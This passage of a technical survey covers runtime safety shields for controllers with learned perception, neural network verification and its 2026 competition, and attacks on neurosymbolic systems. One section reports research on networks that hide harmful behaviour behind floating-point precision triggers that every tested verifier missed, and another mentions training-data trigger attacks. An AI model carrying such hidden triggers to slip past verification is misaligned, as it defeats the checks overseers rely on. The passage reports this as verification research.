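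### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks:

- TaxiNet has 16 states. Its error rates come from real images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) had already tabulated the network's mistakes on 11,108 test samples.
- Obstacle is a grid with 50 states in which a robot must avoid certain cells. It has only three possible reports, so each report fits many states.
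- CartPole requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. It has 82 states and 82 reports.
- Refuel is a grid with limited fuel. It has 344 states and 29 reports, none of which directly shows whether the robot has crashed or run out of fuel.

The simplest shield uses only the current report. The single-belief shield uses the whole history but treats the estimated error rates as exact. The interval shield is the one described above. The sampled version replaces its bounds with up to 500 sample beliefs. The fifth shield, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), tracks which states are possible but ignores how probable they are.

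The same kind of learned controller proposed the actions in every test. If the shield blocked a proposal, a random permitted action replaced it. A run could fail, become stuck because the shield permitted no action, or finish safely. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome when the researchers chose each shield's threshold to minimise failures. They ran each setting 200 times, with error rates drawn at random within the intervals.

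| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current report only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Possible states only (Carr and colleagues) | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
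| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too large | Too large |

The interval shield did best on TaxiNet among the shields that let a useful number of runs finish. Its failure rate was 10 points below that of the single-belief shield. Its one-point lead over the sampled-belief shield could easily be due to chance, since each rate has a margin of error of about six points. All the failure rates are also slightly understated, because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results. On TaxiNet, the interval shield failed more often at a threshold of 0.95 than at 0.90, which is probably noise.

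On CartPole, a single report almost identifies the state, so the shields hardly differed. Carr and colleagues' shield could not use TaxiNet's reports at all, because it treats a state with a probability of 0.0001 the same as one with 0.49, and no action was safe in every state that remained possible.

Choosing thresholds to maximise safe runs gives a different ranking:

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
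|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current report only | 64 / 0 / 36 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| Possible states only (Carr and colleagues) | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too large |
| Single belief | 36 / 1 / 63 | 30 / 28 / 42 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
| Sampled beliefs | 39 / 1 / 60 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 | Too large | Too large |

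Scarbro and Mangal also searched the intervals for the error rates that would cause the most failures. On TaxiNet, the interval shield's lowest failure rate rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but its stuck rate rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. The search was small and probably missed the true worst case. Some shields failed less often with these "adversarial" rates than with random ones.

A separate test with simulated taxiway images compared these shields with the earlier conformal shield. At a confidence level of 99.5%, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished safely in only 2%. At 95%, it never got stuck, but it failed in 75% of runs. The interval shield failed in 32% of runs, got stuck in 46% and finished safely in 22%. The conformal shield does not use the history or distinguish between probable and improbable states in its set, which may explain why it had no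 useful middle setting. This test involved no change in the data, so it provides no evidence about how much a loss of exchangeability matters in practice.

The interval shield's main practical limit is computing time. On TaxiNet, each decision took an average of 83 milliseconds, compared with 21 for sampled beliefs and less than 0.01 for a single belief. The interval method was already impractical for CartPole's 82 states. Sampling worked on all four tasks, taking 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel, but it has no guarantee because it may miss the worst belief.

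### Blocking everything or admitting failures

When given the true state, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield always has at least one action it can permit. This is no longer guaranteed when the state is uncertain. An aircraft on the left of the taxiway may have to steer right, and one on the right may have to steer left. If both positions remain plausible, every action is wrong for one of them. The shield will then block every action if it requires a high probability of safety, and lowering that threshold means permitting actions that could be unsafe.

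Calculations that use the history can improve this trade-off, as comparing the first and third rows of each table shows for TaxiNet, but they cannot supply information that the camera never captured. On Obstacle, even the interval shield left a choice between 5.5% of runs failing with 14% safe and 20.5% failing with 31% safe.

How much a stuck run matters depends on whether the vehicle can stop safely. A taxiing aircraft can stop and call for a person, so blocking every action may cause only a delay. A drone in the air or a car on a motorway needs another safe option. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that a runtime safety system therefore needs a backup controller and a rule for switching to it, not just an alarm. The experiments ended each stuck run without testing a backup, so the stuck rates measure how often a backup would have to take over, but not whether it would succeed.

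### The guarantee in full

Scarbro and Mangal's theorem covers a system with finitely many states and exactly known dynamics. Let C be a set of safe states, and suppose that the system starts in C. Let γ be the minimum probability of staying in C for one step after an action that a shield with perfect perception would permit. If the interval shield permits every action taken over H steps, then

P_D( P(the system stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ) ≥ λ.

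The inner probability is over what happens while the system runs, and the outer one, P_D, is over the labelled data used to build the intervals. If many teams each collected their own data and built a shield from it, on average at least a fraction λ of the shields would achieve the safety level in the brackets. We cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular shield achieves it.

The guaranteed probability of avoiding failure falls quickly as the number of steps grows. In the four benchmarks γ is 1, so a threshold of 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a TaxiNet run avoids failure for 20 steps. In the experiment with random error rates, 66% of TaxiNet runs avoided failure. For Obstacle, the guarantee over 25 steps was 28%, while 94.5% of runs avoided failure. These figures count stuck runs as successes, because a stuck system has not left the safe states.

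To guarantee 95% over 20 steps, β must be about 0.9974. In the two-position example, a single report would pass this threshold only if the upper bound on both error rates were at most about 0.26%. That would require more than 1,000 error-free frames for each position, even with the less demanding one-sided bound. A longer history could reduce the number of frames, but a taxiing aircraft has to make far more than 20 decisions.

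The experiments used intervals with a 5% significance level. If that level applied to each of TaxiNet's 256 intervals separately, the paper's argument would not support any positive confidence level λ that all the intervals were right, because 256 × 5% is far more than 100%.

### When conditions change

A guarantee based on separate error rates for each state still holds when the policy changes, but it can fail when the rates change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate table of errors for each, because a single table would average the two. If a network misreads 2% of bright images and 20% of dark ones, and 90% of the labelled images are bright, the combined error rate is 3.8%. At dusk the true rate is 20%, so a shield built from the combined data would permit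 turns that it should block.

Scarbro and Mangal suggest that intervals give some protection against such changes, because they allow the rates to differ from the estimates. But the width of an interval depends on the number of labelled frames, not on how much the conditions may change. With 30,000 error-free frames instead of 300, the upper bound on the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, so the shield tolerates less change. To protect against dusk, engineers need dark images or a margin added for that purpose.

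Dividing positions into ranges can cause a similar problem. If a new controller keeps the aircraft at the outer edge of a range, it may raise the error rate for that range even though the state in the model is the same. Scarbro and Mangal mention work by Cleaveland and colleagues that widens the intervals to allow for differences within a range.

The belief calculation also assumes that, given the true state, perception errors are independent from one report to the next. In the two-position example, a second report of "left" raised the worst case from 0.85 to 0.97. But if a smear on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause the second as well, so the repeated report adds almost no evidence. The shield's confidence would still rise with every frame, even though the aircraft was not on the left.

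*Towards Safe World Models* warns about this kind of shared fault. A safety filter that reads the planner's corrupted camera stream can repeat the planner's mistake, so the paper recommends that the filter use at least partly independent evidence. For the aircraft, a second source such as satellite positioning could reveal a smeared lens. Zheng and colleagues add that a perception component should report "unknown" when its operating conditions no longer hold. A shield can then hand over to a backup, provided that something other than the affected network can detect the change.

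## Verifying the neural network and joining the proofs

A shield with learned perception relies on error rates that engineers estimate from labelled images. For some properties, they can replace these estimates with a proof about the network itself. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a precise statement about its outputs is either true or false. It is harder to relate such a statement, which is about lists of numbers, to cars, roads and pedestrians.

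### Properties of a trained network

The standard property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call a network f robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here ‖·‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small constants. For an image classifier, the usual requirement is that the label stays the same. If ε is 1/255, each colour value may rise or fall by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. A small image with 3,072 colour values then has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants, too many to test one by one.

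A robust network can still be wrong. If it labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign and gives every nearby image the same label, it satisfies the definition of robustness.

Other properties depend on what the inputs mean. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of networks that advise a pilot how to avoid a collision, based on five measurements, including the distance and angle to another aircraft. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

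### Bounding the output

Most verifiers calculate bounds that hold for a whole set of inputs at once. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 0.6. Interval arithmetic works through the network as follows:

1. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
2. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
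3. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so y lies in [−0.5, 1].

The output equals x up to x = 0.5 and x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 after that, so the true range is [0, 0.5]. The method is sound because its interval contains every possible output, but its upper bound of 1 is too loose to prove that y ≤ 0.6, which is true. That bound combines x = 1 in one term with x ≤ 0.5 in the other, and x can't take both values at once.

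Splitting the input range gives tighter bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5, the method returns exactly [0, 0.5]. Above 0.5, a piece of width w has an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 complete the proof. This approach, called branch and bound, soon takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. For example, cutting each of 20 inputs into ten pieces gives 10²⁰ boxes.

A better method keeps the bounds as formulas in x for as long as possible. When x is above 0.5, both ReLU terms are active, x cancels out, and the upper bound is exactly 0.5, so a single split is enough. The best current verifiers combine such formulas with branch and bound, though in the worst case the number of cases still doubles with every ReLU that could be active or inactive.

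### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, presented in Lisbon in July. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool could solve a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won by solving 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

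Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main track.

The table shows the winner's results on six benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
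| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | Not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 |

When researchers introduced the ACAS Xu benchmark, some of the properties took days to check and other checks never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

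The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of the properties tested on it allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound, and their benchmark excludes problems that a simple method could solve.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. In the last benchmark, one classifier of small colour images labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% when colour values changed by up to 2/255. Another network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and robustness could be proved for 35.5% with changes of up to 8/255. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

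Language models are much further from full verification. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, still predicts the same next token when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in 450 tests, but reduced the share of certified cases in one setting from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers chose the factor by experiment, these certificates are strong evidence rather than proofs.

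### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier is complex software, and some competition entries gave wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for nnenum. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark designed to contain hard-to-find counterexamples.

Other benchmarks would not expose such errors. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have scored about as well. ACT's result may still be a breakthrough, but the tool gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

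Checking a verifier's proofs is easier than verifying the verifier itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how researchers took the first approach with Marabou, a verifier that splits a problem into cases and reduces each to linear inequalities. Suppose one case requires both x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −1, so the case is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, the inequalities in any unsolvable linear system can be multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added to produce such a contradiction. Marabou can therefore output the multipliers for each case, and a much simpler program can check the sums.

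The first checker was written in C++ and had not been proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote one in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved it correct there. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a checker can confirm, but in 2026 they still accepted a tool's result without proof unless another tool found a valid counterexample.

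### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Verifiers usually treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, while computers store a fixed number of digits and round after each operation.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result. In standard double precision with downward rounding, a computer that works from left to right evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0, because it can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, but it evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

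A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. The outputs of the two versions normally differ only slightly, but an attacker can design a network that magnifies the difference.

The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. A network could use this difference to turn on harmful behaviour only on single-precision hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks with triggers based on precision and the order of operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

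The competition's organisers face the same problem when they check counterexamples, which they run in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample's output violates the property only after allowing a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed to have proved the property. Both answers may be defensible, since a property can hold in real arithmetic and fail after rounding.

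Verifying the code that actually runs would avoid the mismatch, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers don't scale well to large networks, so developers use real-number models or ordinary testing instead. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding errors have known limits.

### From vectors to the whole program

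Users care about what the whole program does, and the network is only one part of it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, write such a program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The embedding e turns an object or measurement into a vector, the network f turns that vector into another, and u turns the result back into something meaningful, such as a steering command, which the symbolic program s uses.

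A proof about the whole program needs three properties. Ξ concerns the network's vectors, Φ concerns meaningful inputs and outputs, and Ψ concerns the behaviour of the program. The argument then has three parts:

- Network: Ξ(f) holds.
- Link: for any network g, if Ξ(g) holds, then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) holds.
- Program: for any function h, if Φ(h) holds, then Ψ(s(h)) holds.

Together they imply Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)). Network verifiers can prove the network part, and proof assistants such as Agda, a programming language in which people also write proofs, are good at the program part. Neither kind of tool is well suited to the link, because network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary code in e and u, and the largest network anyone had verified entirely in a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. Daggitt and colleagues call this difficulty the embedding gap.

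Their tool, Vehicle, lets an engineer write Φ once, in meaningful units, together with the embedding. It then translates the specification into a query for a network verifier, a statement for a proof assistant and a penalty to use in training. Without it, engineers usually write the specification separately for each tool and judge informally that the versions mean the same thing.

### A completed proof for a car in a crosswind

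Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to verify a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a network corrects its sideways velocity using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. The property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and each reading is within 0.25 metres of the true position.

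The proof needs one property of the controller. Let x be the current reading and y the previous one, both measured from the centre of the road. If both are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

Arithmetic shows why this is enough. Suppose the car is at position p and was at q one step earlier. If its velocity and the wind did not change, it would move by p − q again and reach 2p − q. Its next position is therefore 2p − q, plus the controller's correction, plus the change in wind speed.

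Each reading is off by at most 0.25 metres, so 2x − y differs from 2p − q by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is then less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is the edge of the road. The next reading will be within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies again. The Agda proof uses induction to cover any number of steps.

The network itself never receives metres. Its embedding replaces each reading x with (x + 4)/8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 into 0 to 1. Writing a and b for the converted readings, the network property Ξ becomes:

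if a and b are between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then |f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25.

Few engineers would recognise this as a rule about staying on a road. If someone forgot the conversion and gave the verifier the formula in metres, the verifier might prove a statement that is true but irrelevant to the car. Vehicle does the conversion automatically and passes Ξ to Marabou for checking.

The result still depends on Vehicle's translation, Marabou, and the model of the wind and sensor. It also applies only to a network that calculates exactly. If sensor errors could reach 0.4 metres, the same calculation would give a limit of 3.45 metres, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the car stays on the road.

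Komendantskaya uses the term proof-carrying neurosymbolic code for programs developed together with such proofs in one consistent environment, so that the proofs keep matching the code. Her example is a car that follows another and must brake in time. The car's motion is continuous, so the proof needs a tool that handles differential equations, such as KeYmaera X. In 2025 Vehicle connected only to Marabou and Agda, not to KeYmaera X.

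Specifications have also become easier to write. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, had no formal definition, could refer to only one network at a time and needed a couple of thousand lines for a one-line robustness property. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and lets a query refer to several networks. Every benchmark in the competition's main track had a version in the new format.

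### Why pixels have no formula for a pedestrian

The crosswind car's embedding can be written as one line of arithmetic. With a camera, the embedding maps a street scene to a vector listing the brightness of every pixel. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, a verifier would need a precondition that is true for exactly those vectors that show a pedestrian.

Nobody knows how to write that formula, because pedestrians differ in size, posture and clothing, and the same dark vertical strip may be a leg in one image and a lamp post in another. If engineers could write it, they could use it instead of the network.

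Cordeiro and colleagues point out that, in most cases, there is no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image, but such regions leave out most ordinary variation. If a person in a black coat stands in front of a white wall and moves one pixel to the left, some pixels change from white to black, which is 255 times the change that a limit of 1/255 allows.

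One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, covers real camera movement, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and refuted six.

Another approach describes the input with a few numbers instead of pixels. In a benchmark based on a taxiing aircraft, one network generates the runway camera's image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation. The designers joined this network to the controller so that the verifier, α,β-CROWN, could check ranges of positions and headings. It proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted the other. The proofs cover only images that the first network can generate, so they don't apply to a wet taxiway if that network never generates puddles.

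Text has a similar problem. The sentence classifiers in the competition receive each sentence as 30 numbers. To represent rewordings of a sentence, the designers used the smallest box containing the numbers for a set of paraphrases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. A proof for a box also doesn't cover paraphrases outside it.

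### When a premise is only probable

If nobody can prove that perception works, engineers can still state it as an assumption and prove the rest. The general method is assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form, for a component M₁ that feeds a component M₂, the rule is:

- If A holds, M₁ guarantees G.
- If G holds, M₂ guarantees P.
- Therefore, if A holds, M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

For the crosswind car, A might be that the sensor works, G might be that each reading is within 0.25 metres, and P might be that the car stays on the road. The car's movements also affect later readings, so the argument would be circular if each part assumed that the other always worked. The proof avoids circularity by deriving each position only from earlier ones.

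The rule needs G to hold at every step. Suppose a camera and a network replace the sensor, and each reading is accurate with a probability of 99%. Over 100 steps, the chance that every reading is accurate depends on how the errors are related:

| How the errors occur | Chance that all 100 readings are accurate |
|---|---|
| All in the same 1% of journeys | 99% |
| Independently | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6% |
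| Exactly one per journey, at a random step | 0% |

Every row is consistent with 99% accuracy at each step. If engineers don't know how the errors depend on one another, they can use the union bound, under which the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. Here the sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, so the bound gives no assurance. To guarantee a 99% chance of a journey without errors this way, each reading would need to be 99.99% accurate.

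The 36.6% figure is a valid lower bound even without full independence, as long as each reading has at least a 99% chance of being accurate given that all the earlier ones were. This condition can fail if, for example, the risk of error grows as the lens gets dirtier during a journey. The guarantee for the interval shield multiplies probabilities in a similar way.

The proof no longer applies once a reading is inaccurate, but the car may still stay on the road. A reading that is 0.3 metres off, for example, would take the car past the edge only if the wind and the other reading were also close to their worst cases. The 36.6% is therefore a lower bound on safety, and the true figure could be much higher.

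### Attacks on systems with symbolic parts

Attackers can make errors far more common than in ordinary use. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for people to notice, to make the network's output wrong. The rules applied to that output can't correct the error if the wrong symbols are plausible.

A symbolic component could still help by replacing a learned step that an attacker might exploit. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this idea with Scallop, the neurosymbolic language that can keep only the most probable proofs. The tests compared Scallop programs with fully neural systems that used the same kind of network for perception. The tasks included adding two, three or five handwritten digits, classifying objects using a small knowledge base, identifying leaves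 and recognising speech.

The attackers in these tests had full access to the system, including its symbolic rules. Richards and colleagues measured the share of the original accuracy that an attack removed, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% loss. They also tested attacks that planted a hidden trigger in the training data.

Adding symbolic rules helped on tasks with well-defined operations, such as arithmetic, and large inputs, such as five images at once, but not on others. A fully neural system struggles to learn addition with inputs that large because very large and very small sums are rare in the training data. The neurosymbolic systems were also much more accurate in these cases, so their advantage may come from learning the task better rather than from greater resistance to attack.

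Keeping more proofs in Scallop made little or no difference on many tasks. On the leaf task, the models' accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change pixel values by 3%, so the researchers had to weaken the attack to compare the systems.

When a neurosymbolic system had taken a reasoning shortcut by learning concepts with the wrong meanings, attacks did more damage, even though its ordinary accuracy matched that of the neural system. Developers can spot some of these shortcuts by inspecting the intermediate symbols, which a fully neural system doesn't provide.

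All of these results were measured against particular attacks on fairly small networks. A stronger attack could reduce accuracy further, whereas a proof of local robustness rules out any successful attack within its limits.

### Contracts between neural and symbolic parts

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods were only partly sufficient for checking the neural and symbolic parts separately, and called for testing frameworks designed for neurosymbolic systems. Two proposals from 2026 focus on what passes between the parts.

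Zheng and colleagues want each learned component to have an assume-guarantee contract. The assumptions might cover sensor quality, weather and delays, and the expected properties might cover calibration, response time and consistency from one moment to the next. For the crosswind car, the contract could guarantee an error of at most 0.25 metres with a stated probability, given daylight and a clean lens.

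These contracts can contain probabilities or sets of possible values, because few learned components can be guaranteed to give a single correct answer. Zheng and colleagues would let a language model draft the contracts, but other tools would have to check that each draft is consistent, can be satisfied and matches the system's observed behaviour. They also want engineers to update the contract whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions change. A retrained network may violate a guarantee that the old one met, even if it is more accurate on average.

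*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* sets conditions on each use of a message. A claim counts as reliable only if the accepted knowledge of the field, the system's sources and the messages currently in its context each support it without also supporting its opposite. Before acting, the system must also confirm that the evidence is up to date and that it has permission to act. For instance, a contract for the camera could allow a controller to accept a reading only if a recent check had found the lens clean.

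Such checks need observations that distinguish a clean lens from a dirty one. The paper proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of observation services is NP-complete, even when designers can list every possible situation in a table. It also leaves the interpretation of messages to the application's developers, who must still decide what counts as a pedestrian.
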